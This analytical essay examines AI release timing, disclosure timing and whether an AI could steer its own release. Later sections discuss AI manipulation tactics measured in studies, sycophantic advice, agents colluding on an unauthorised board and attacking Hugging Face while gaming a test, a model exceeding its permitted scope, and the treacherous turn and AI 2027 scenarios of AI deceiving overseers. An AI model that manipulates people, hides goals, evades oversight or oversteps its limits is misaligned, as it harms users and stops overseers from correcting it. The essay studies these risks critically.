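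### Claude Mythos and the marketing charge

Accusations of fear-based marketing grew much stronger on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos was very good at finding unknown flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to a few companies it had vetted, including Apple and Amazon, through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to protect important software before others got hold of the model.

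Critics saw the warning as a sales pitch. The Straits Times column notes that Anthropic released a slick video with it and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared such warnings to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase the engineer Gene Amdahl popularized in the 1970s when complaining about IBM's marketing. The comparison is a little loose, because Amdahl complained that IBM made customers nervous about buying from its competitors, whereas Anthropic was warning people about its own product.

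Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about AI's dangers help to sell it, whether or not anyone intends them to and even if the dangers are real. If he is right, we can't judge a company's sincerity by whether it benefits from a warning.

Security is a good reason to restrict such a model, and it has nothing to do with marketing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between someone defending software and someone attacking it. The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. The attacker can also study the released repair, work out what it fixed and attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

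In this analysis, restricted early access is best for the defender because it has the better AI model for a while when the attacker has only the old one. Immediate release speeds up both sides, but the defender still has more to do. Complete secrecy gives the defender no advantage because neither side gets the new model.

The exact results depend on rough estimates, because Landolt and colleagues took their figures for how much AI helps each side from a panel of language models. They also assume that attackers can't get the new model early. A leak, or an equally good model from a rival company, would remove the advantage. In the model in Gans's *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an attacker who expects a bank to repair its software hurries to attack first. Depending on how much is lost through delay, the best choice can be to withhold the AI model,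 give defenders early access or release it at once.

There is also evidence that the danger from Mythos was real. Landolt and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute found it to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network break-in from beginning to end, and that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the model's public release. The column in The Straits Times had said that it was hard to judge Anthropic's warnings without any insight into the model. The outside tests and repairs provide some of that insight, and they make it hard to dismiss the restriction as a stunt.

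This evidence doesn't show why Anthropic chose that week or why it made a video. One way to distinguish security from publicity as a motive could be to look at what ended the restriction. A company that cared about security would widen access once the important repairs were finished, even if the timing was inconvenient, while one that cared about publicity would widen it when that helped a share sale or took attention from a competitor. How much a company gives up also matters. A restricted launch is weaker evidence of caution than OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, because Anthropic could still give Mythos to some of its most valuable partners.

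### When companies admit that something went wrong

The dates on which AI companies disclosed security incidents in 2026 raise the same problem. The company usually knows about an incident first and has some choice over when to disclose it.

Delaying an announcement can be responsible. By convention, people who find a software flaw give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish, with a possible 30-day extension. If an AI agent has broken into another organisation's computers, its developer may need time to work out what happened, warn the victim and close the hole. An immediate announcement might help other attackers. But the developer might instead be waiting for a busy news day or the end of a share sale.

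We can't tell from one date whether a company timed a disclosure deliberately or the timing was a coincidence. Suppose a fifth of working days have a big scheduled event, such as an election or a summit. Then one in five honestly timed disclosures will fall on such a day by chance. If a company made 20 disclosures, we would expect about four to do so, and only eight or more would be unusual enough to be suspicious. AI companies should be trying to avoid having that many serious incidents to disclose, so this kind of evidence may never be very good.

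DeHaan had the same difficulty with earnings announcements. Companies change their announcement dates so often for innocent reasons that a deliberate change doesn't stand out, and he says it is impossible to know from the data what a firm intended in any single case.

The most useful other evidence is a list of the dates when staff first noticed the incident, understood it, told the victim and told the public. Three weeks between noticing the incident and understanding it might only mean that the investigation was difficult, but the same delay between telling the victim and telling the public, with no repairs still to make, would need a better explanation. Comparing serious incidents with trivial ones would also help, because a company that hides bad news can be expected to delay announcing the serious ones longer, even after allowing for the extra work they require.

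People sometimes record their motive for timing a release. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, the British government adviser Jo Moore sent colleagues a memo calling it "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". The memo leaked, and it remains one of the best-known pieces of evidence for this kind of timing. Without such a document, people who are sure they know why a company published on a certain day are mostly guessing.

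Companies also have less control over disclosures than over launches, because a victim, a regulator or a former employee may speak first. A company that waits for a convenient date risks having the news come out at a worse time, and the public may then be angrier about the delay than about the incident.

### What people think of AI after all these launches

Researchers can measure the immediate reaction to a launch by collecting posts about the company from the weeks before and after it, and having software score them as positive or negative. If the share of positive posts falls from 60% to 50%, the launch probably went badly, but the drop wouldn't show that the date was the cause. People might dislike the model or its price, and those who post in launch week may not be the same people who posted the week before. Like Facebook's word counts, the scores also measure what people write, which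 isn't always what they feel.

To better study the effect of the date itself, researchers could look at launches that happened to fall on a day when unexpected news broke, almost as if the busy day had been assigned at random. They could compare these with launches of similar products on quiet days. OpenAI's 6.2 models, which one newsletter described as lost among the other news, might be an example of a busy-day launch. If the busy-day launches got fewer posts but the same share of positive ones, that would show that timing affects how much attention a release gets but not what people think of it.

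Over longer periods, managed launches haven't made the public fond of AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Serazio, citing a June 2026 Pew survey, calls AI a deeply unpopular technology. This is despite heavy advertising. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, many of them about how it makes people more capable and efficient.

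AI's poor showing in polls suggests that companies can't control public opinion by choosing release dates well, but timing may still have some effect, since opinion might have been even worse without it. Companies may also care less about the average citizen than about investors, business customers and legislators, and frightening warnings could impress investors while putting off everyone else. Those warnings may even have contributed to AI's unpopularity, in which case companies do influence how people feel about AI, but by making them like it less.

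The polls are stronger evidence against a lasting effect of timing. Concern rose sharply between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, then barely moved for two years, although companies launched dozens of models on many different dates. A well-chosen date might improve the reaction for a week without changing the results of an annual survey, and that could still matter a lot to a company selling shares that week.

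Companies could study the effect of timing by staggering releases across countries, as some already do for legal or technical reasons. If a company picked the order of countries at random and surveyed people in all of them each week, it could see how the reaction depended on what else was in the news when the product arrived. The experiment would probably understate the effect of the date, because people in the later countries would already have heard about the launch, but it would still provide better evidence than anyone has now.

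## Whether an AI system would steer opinion or its own release unasked

In every case of release timing so far, people chose the date. For an AI system to time its own release strategically, without anyone asking it to, five things would have to be true at once:

- **A stake in the reaction.** The system acts as though it matters what people think of it or when it comes out.
- **A model of the audience.** It can predict how people would react on different dates.
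- **Influence over the date.** Something it does affects when the company launches it.
- **Continuity.** It keeps to the same plan for weeks, across many separate conversations.
- **Escape from notice.** The people who oversee it don't spot the plan, or spot it too late.

The five conditions are not independent. A system capable enough to follow a plan for weeks would probably also be better at predicting people and at hiding what it was doing. Multiplying the conditions' probabilities would therefore probably understate the chance that all five hold. If each had a 50% chance, for example, multiplying would give only about 3%. The evidence also differs a lot from one condition to the next, and a single overall number would hide those differences.

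### A stake in the reaction

Training could give a language model something like a stake in its launch going well, even though the model gets no bonus for it. Training strengthens whatever earns good scores, and output that makes the model look good often does. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, calls one such tendency "self-presentation", a habit of framing results in the best possible light. A model with this habit might report that it had finished a program without mentioning that a test failed.

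That is very different from caring about a launch. GPT-4o learned from users' ratings to flatter them, which also made people like the model more, but a tendency to please individual users isn't a plan to shape public opinion. Researchers can test whether models have a stronger inclination to influence people by counting how often a model uses manipulative tactics when nobody has told it to.

### How often a model manipulates without instructions

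Akbulut and colleagues provide the most detailed count, from nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a bonus payment on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

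In each setting, about a third of the participants read the slanted information cards. The rest talked with the model, which always had a hidden goal. For about half of this group, the researchers had told the model to use manipulative tactics.

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model check every reply from the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, blaming an out-group, casting doubt on the people around the user, and casting doubt on the user's own perception. They also ran simulated conversations in which a second model played the participant. In one version, Gemini had no side to argue and only had to help the participant decide.

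| Instructions to the model | Replies with a manipulative tactic, real participants | Same, simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the participant decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The 8.8% figure is the most likely to mislead, because the model still had a side to argue for. Only the 1.9% figure comes close to describing an AI system acting unasked, and it was measured in conversations with no human participants.

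Even the 1.9% rate may be too high. The model that did the counting misjudged about 5% of a set of clear examples, so errors alone could produce that rate. On a set of borderline cases, it agreed with human readers only 57% of the time. If the rate is real, a popular assistant would give a great many such replies. But they would change public opinion only if most of them pushed the same way, and there is no reason to expect that from a model with no goal.

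The next table shows efficacy as the share of people who began on the opposite side and switched to the side the cards or the model favoured, calculated from the study's counts.

| Subject | Cards | Model with hidden goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with a manipulative tactic, but barely changed how many people switched sides. The difference in effect between the two versions of the model was small enough to be due to chance on both policy and finance. A model could therefore manipulate often with little effect, which is why the researchers argue for measuring propensity and efficacy separately.

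Health was the exception, because there the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards and was worse at strengthening a preference people already had. Telling it to manipulate did make a clear difference. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about medical subjects made it dull, since participants found it more repetitive and less helpful there. The cards were also unusually persuasive in the health studies, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups.

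Fewer people backed their new opinions with money. In finance, 60% to 62% of those who had talked with a model staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who had read cards. Talking with a model had no clear effect on donations to the policy campaigns or spending on supplements. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests a model only on Americans could miss a problem elsewhere.

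People changed their minds less when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations are weak, and the model may have tried guilt on people who were already resisting it. Still, they don't support the idea that a model told to manipulate would do best by appealing to guilt or fear.

The study is mainly evidence about what people could do with Gemini. In Google's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says the researchers simulated misuse and that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

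### Where safety frameworks put manipulation

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. Several frameworks now cover manipulation, but mostly as something a person does with a model.

The first version of OpenAI's framework had a category for persuasion. At its highest level, a model could produce content that would lead almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the category in April of that year and kept three others, which cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the company removed it because persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. Zvi was unconvinced. He agreed that society has to deal with many forms of persuasion, but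 thought OpenAI should still watch for a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything.

OpenAI has since covered manipulation again in a separate document, written to comply with Californian and European rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks and mentions influence operations and election interference. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That seems sensible for a network of fake accounts, which leaves traces as it operates, but it would not help against a model that influenced the decision to release it, because monitoring would start only after the release.

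Google added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets an exploratory threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google argues against very expensive security for such a model, reasoning that the harm would come fairly slowly and society could defend itself. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this ability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

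Other developers have made similar additions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses manipulation alongside weapons and hacking, and Anthropic included manipulation in a compliance framework in December 2025.

Google treats manipulation as misuse, so a model acting on its own would come under a different threshold, "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this threshold if it is good enough at learning about its own circumstances and evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. OpenAI's nearest category is loss of control. Suppose a model nudged its developers towards an early launch by giving them a series of polite, slightly too optimistic answers. Nobody would have misused it, and people could still switch it off, so it isn't obvious which part of either framework would apply.

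### Predicting the audience

AI systems are already fairly good at predicting what will persuade one person in one conversation. In the British experiments on political issues, a small model became much more persuasive when a second model picked its replies.

Predicting how a country would react to a launch in June instead of March is a different skill from picking replies, and harder to learn. The model that picked the replies learned from thousands of scored conversations, but there have been only a few dozen major AI launches, and each happened once, amid different news. Even people who have timed announcements for years get it wrong. Managers who saved bad results for Fridays apparently did. A very capable system might do better by reasoning from general knowledge of people, but nobody has tested this.

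### The party for GPT-5.5

In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the date of its launch party, not its release date. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that the company released the model on 23 April. LatestLY's *Sam Altman Reveals GPT-5.5 Planned Its Own Launch Party for May 5* says that Altman asked it to plan the party after the launch. On 30 April, Altman (2026) announced on X that the model had picked 5 May at 5:55 pm.

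Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Frets That Frontier AI Models Are Acting Strange* that the model also wanted a short toast from the people who built it, did not want to give one itself, and suggested collecting ideas for its successor, GPT-5.6. Altman said OpenAI would do as the model asked, but called the exchange "a strange thing". Landymore wrote that chatbots have always imitated people, and that the story probably showed mainly how infatuated Altman was with his own technology.

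GPT-5.5 did not choose its release date, which was 12 days before the party. Altman asked it about the party and decided to follow its answer, so it did not act unasked. The joke about fives is enough to explain the party's date, and a human planner might well have made the same joke. On the day of the party, OpenAI made a lighter version, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT, but there is no sign that GPT-5.5 influenced that decision.

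The story shows how easily a model could gain some influence over a date. Altman let a model make a small decision about publicity because it was fun. If executives began asking models when to launch products and followed the answers for the same reason, a model would influence launch dates without having schemed to do so.

### Three indirect routes to a release

Even if nobody asks a model about release dates, it might affect its own release through the advice it gives staff, its behavior in tests, or users who campaign for it.

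An AI model could bring its own release forward without aiming to, by agreeing too readily with staff who ask it for advice. Suppose an engineer who is behind schedule asks the company's newest model whether a fault is serious enough to postpone the model's launch. A model trained to please may infer the answer she is hoping for and say that the fault can wait. If 50 engineers ask similar questions that month, the launch may come a week earlier than it should. Leading models already agree with people far more than humans do. In *AI 2027*, an early model called Agent-1 often tells the company's researchers what they want to hear.

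Sycophancy could also delay a launch if the staff were nervous and wanted a reason to wait, so it would usually amplify whatever the company was already inclined to do. To detect a model with an aim of its own, a company could ask it the same question in a hopeful tone and a worried one. A sycophantic model's answer would change with the tone, while a model that aimed at its own release would lean towards launching both times. No public case shows a model's advice changing a launch date, either through sycophancy or through an aim of its own.

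Test results can change release dates. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that early evidence of dangerous hacking skill in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, added urgency to its work on safeguards. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer.

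GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour therefore delayed its own release. The simplest explanation is that the model behaved badly and the tests detected it, since a model aiming for release would have tried to pass them.

Testing can let faulty models through even if none of them tries to deceive anyone. Suppose a company trains 100 models, 20 of which have a serious fault, and its tests catch 15 of those. If it discards the 15, it releases 85 models, of which 5, or about 6%, are faulty. But training is expensive, so the company may prefer to retrain the 15 until they pass. If retraining repairs 10 and only teaches the other 5 to pass the tests, the company releases 100 models, of which 10, or 10%, are faulty, and its tests can't detect any of the remaining faults. What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests therefore matters as much as OpenAI's decision to hold it back.

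OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT within days because users protested, so people's attachment to a model can affect whether it stays available. Platformer later reported that OpenAI had begun to discuss such attachments publicly and said it would consider the risks in future updates.

Some campaigns seem to involve the models more directly. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, collects cases in which chatbots, mostly running on GPT-4o, took on mystical personalities that their users then helped to spread. The users posted manifestos, argued for AI rights and shared prompts meant to bring out the same personality in other people's chatbots. Often the chatbot had apparently written much of the material itself.

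This could happen without the model aiming to recruit supporters, even though it looks like recruitment. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain gets copied more than one that doesn't. Similarly, out of millions of odd conversations, those that happen to produce a publicity-seeking personality are the ones that end up on public forums, where someone like Lopez can find them. Users also contribute a lot. Someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether it is secretly alive will eventually get a yes, and may then ask it to write a manifesto.

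We can't tell from a sample of public posts how often this happens, or whether the chatbots or their users started it. Private transcripts from the beginning of such relationships would be better evidence, especially if they showed chatbots proposing publicity to people who had expressed no interest in it. The cause may hardly matter to a company deciding whether to retire a model, because it gets the same angry messages either way.

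### Keeping a plan going, and hidden

A chatbot usually starts each conversation afresh. Memory features let it recall facts about one user, but don't let it coordinate what it says to many users. Models also don't stay current for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a six-month plan would have taken longer than GPT-5.5's time as the company's newest model.

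Copies of the same model could get round this because they have the same tendencies. If one copy biases its advice towards an early launch, the others probably will too when asked a similar question. The result could look like a conspiracy even if the copies had never exchanged a message.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have also coordinated more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

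This attack is the best evidence that AI systems can sustain a joint effort without their developer knowing. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. They weren't trying to influence the public, and they left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read.

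A plan to shape a launch would have to last longer and avoid detection by the people paid to study the model. It might also leave less evidence, because slightly slanted advice doesn't trigger security alerts the way a break-in does. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that good behaviour before release might be a strategy. He called it the treacherous turn, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and it goes roughly like this:

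1. An AI system has a long-term goal that its makers did not intend.
2. It understands that they would change it or shut it down if they knew.
3. While it is weak, it therefore does best by behaving exactly as a safe system would.
4. Its makers take the good behaviour as evidence of safety and give it more freedom, for example by releasing it.
5. When it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it starts to pursue its real goal.

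If the argument is right, a clean test record is no evidence that a system is safe, because safe and treacherous systems would both have one. But this depends on whether a treacherous system would ever slip up. Suppose we start out 10% confident that a system is treacherous. If treacherous systems never slip up, we should still be 10% confident after the system passes ten tests. If a treacherous system has an independent 30% chance of giving itself away in each test, it would pass all ten only about 3% of the time, and our confidence should fall to about 0.3%.

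Critics of the argument expect a system's makers to catch it trying to deceive people, since it would presumably think of deception before it was clever enough to do it well. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after noticing that it went beyond its permitted scope, but that isn't the same as concealing a goal. A system with a secret plan would have had good reason to stay within bounds.

Bostrom imagined years in which AI systems caused accidents, developers fixed the faults, and smarter systems proved safer. People would reasonably conclude that intelligence makes AI safe, which would be true until a system became able to deceive them. The retraining example above shows a milder version of this problem, in which visible faults disappear faster than hidden ones.

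He also suggested that a system might not try to protect itself. If it expected its makers to replace it with a successor that had the same goal, it might let them, or even fail in a way they found reassuring. This makes the theory hard to test, because both a successful launch and a cancelled one would fit it. Neither should count for much as evidence that a system is treacherous.

The argument assumes that the system has a goal that extends beyond the current conversation, that this goal survives further training, that the system knows enough about its situation to see why it should wait, and that it never reveals the goal by accident. Flattery and self-presentation don't amount to such a goal, because they affect how a model answers now and give it no reason to wait. The experiments on persuasion don't show that current models have one either.

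### Releases in *AI 2027*

Bostrom's argument could apply to almost any advanced system. *AI 2027* is much more specific, with dates, and follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it builds a series of models. Its authors wrote two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it keeps racing against China. Models are withheld, released or used to persuade at several points:

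| Time in the story | What happens | Who decides, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | The public gets Agent-1, which the company has been using for its own research | The company, because rivals have caught up with its previous public model |
| Late 2026 | The public gets a cheaper version, Agent-1-mini | The company, as rivals seem to be catching up again |
| Early 2027 | The company keeps Agent-2 to itself | The company, which cites the danger but mainly wants the model for research |
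| Mid-2027 | The public gets Agent-3-mini, a smaller version of the company's best model | The company |
| Autumn 2027 | Staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and the story leaks | A committee of company leaders and officials, which must choose whether to keep using the model |
| Later, in the racing ending | Agent-5 wins the trust of the people who oversee it | People, who increasingly rely on the system's own advice |

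For most of the story, people time the releases for ordinary commercial reasons. The decision to keep Agent-2 private is closer to what critics accuse real companies of, because the company gives a responsible-sounding reason for something it wanted to do anyway. An AI system talks people into giving it more power only in the racing ending. Agent-5 does this largely by giving advice so good that officials would hate to lose it. This resembles Binder's idea that a capable system could gather support mostly by finding things that benefit both sides, except that Agent-5 hides what it wants.

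The story reaches that point only if AI takes over AI research quickly, so that OpenBrain's models improve faster than anyone can check them. Training also has to produce goals that the company didn't choose, and the systems have to pass those goals on to their successors. The authors say their forecasts are much less grounded after 2026. In November 2025, they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI that matches humans at nearly everything, but that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

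The story also assumes that the people in charge feel unable to stop. The committee has evidence against Agent-4, but a Chinese rival is close behind, so its members have a strong reason to believe reassuring explanations. A system would need much less persuasive skill to win them over than to win over a sceptical public. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is slight evidence against this assumption, because OpenAI was also in a race. But it gave up less than the committee would have, since it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.
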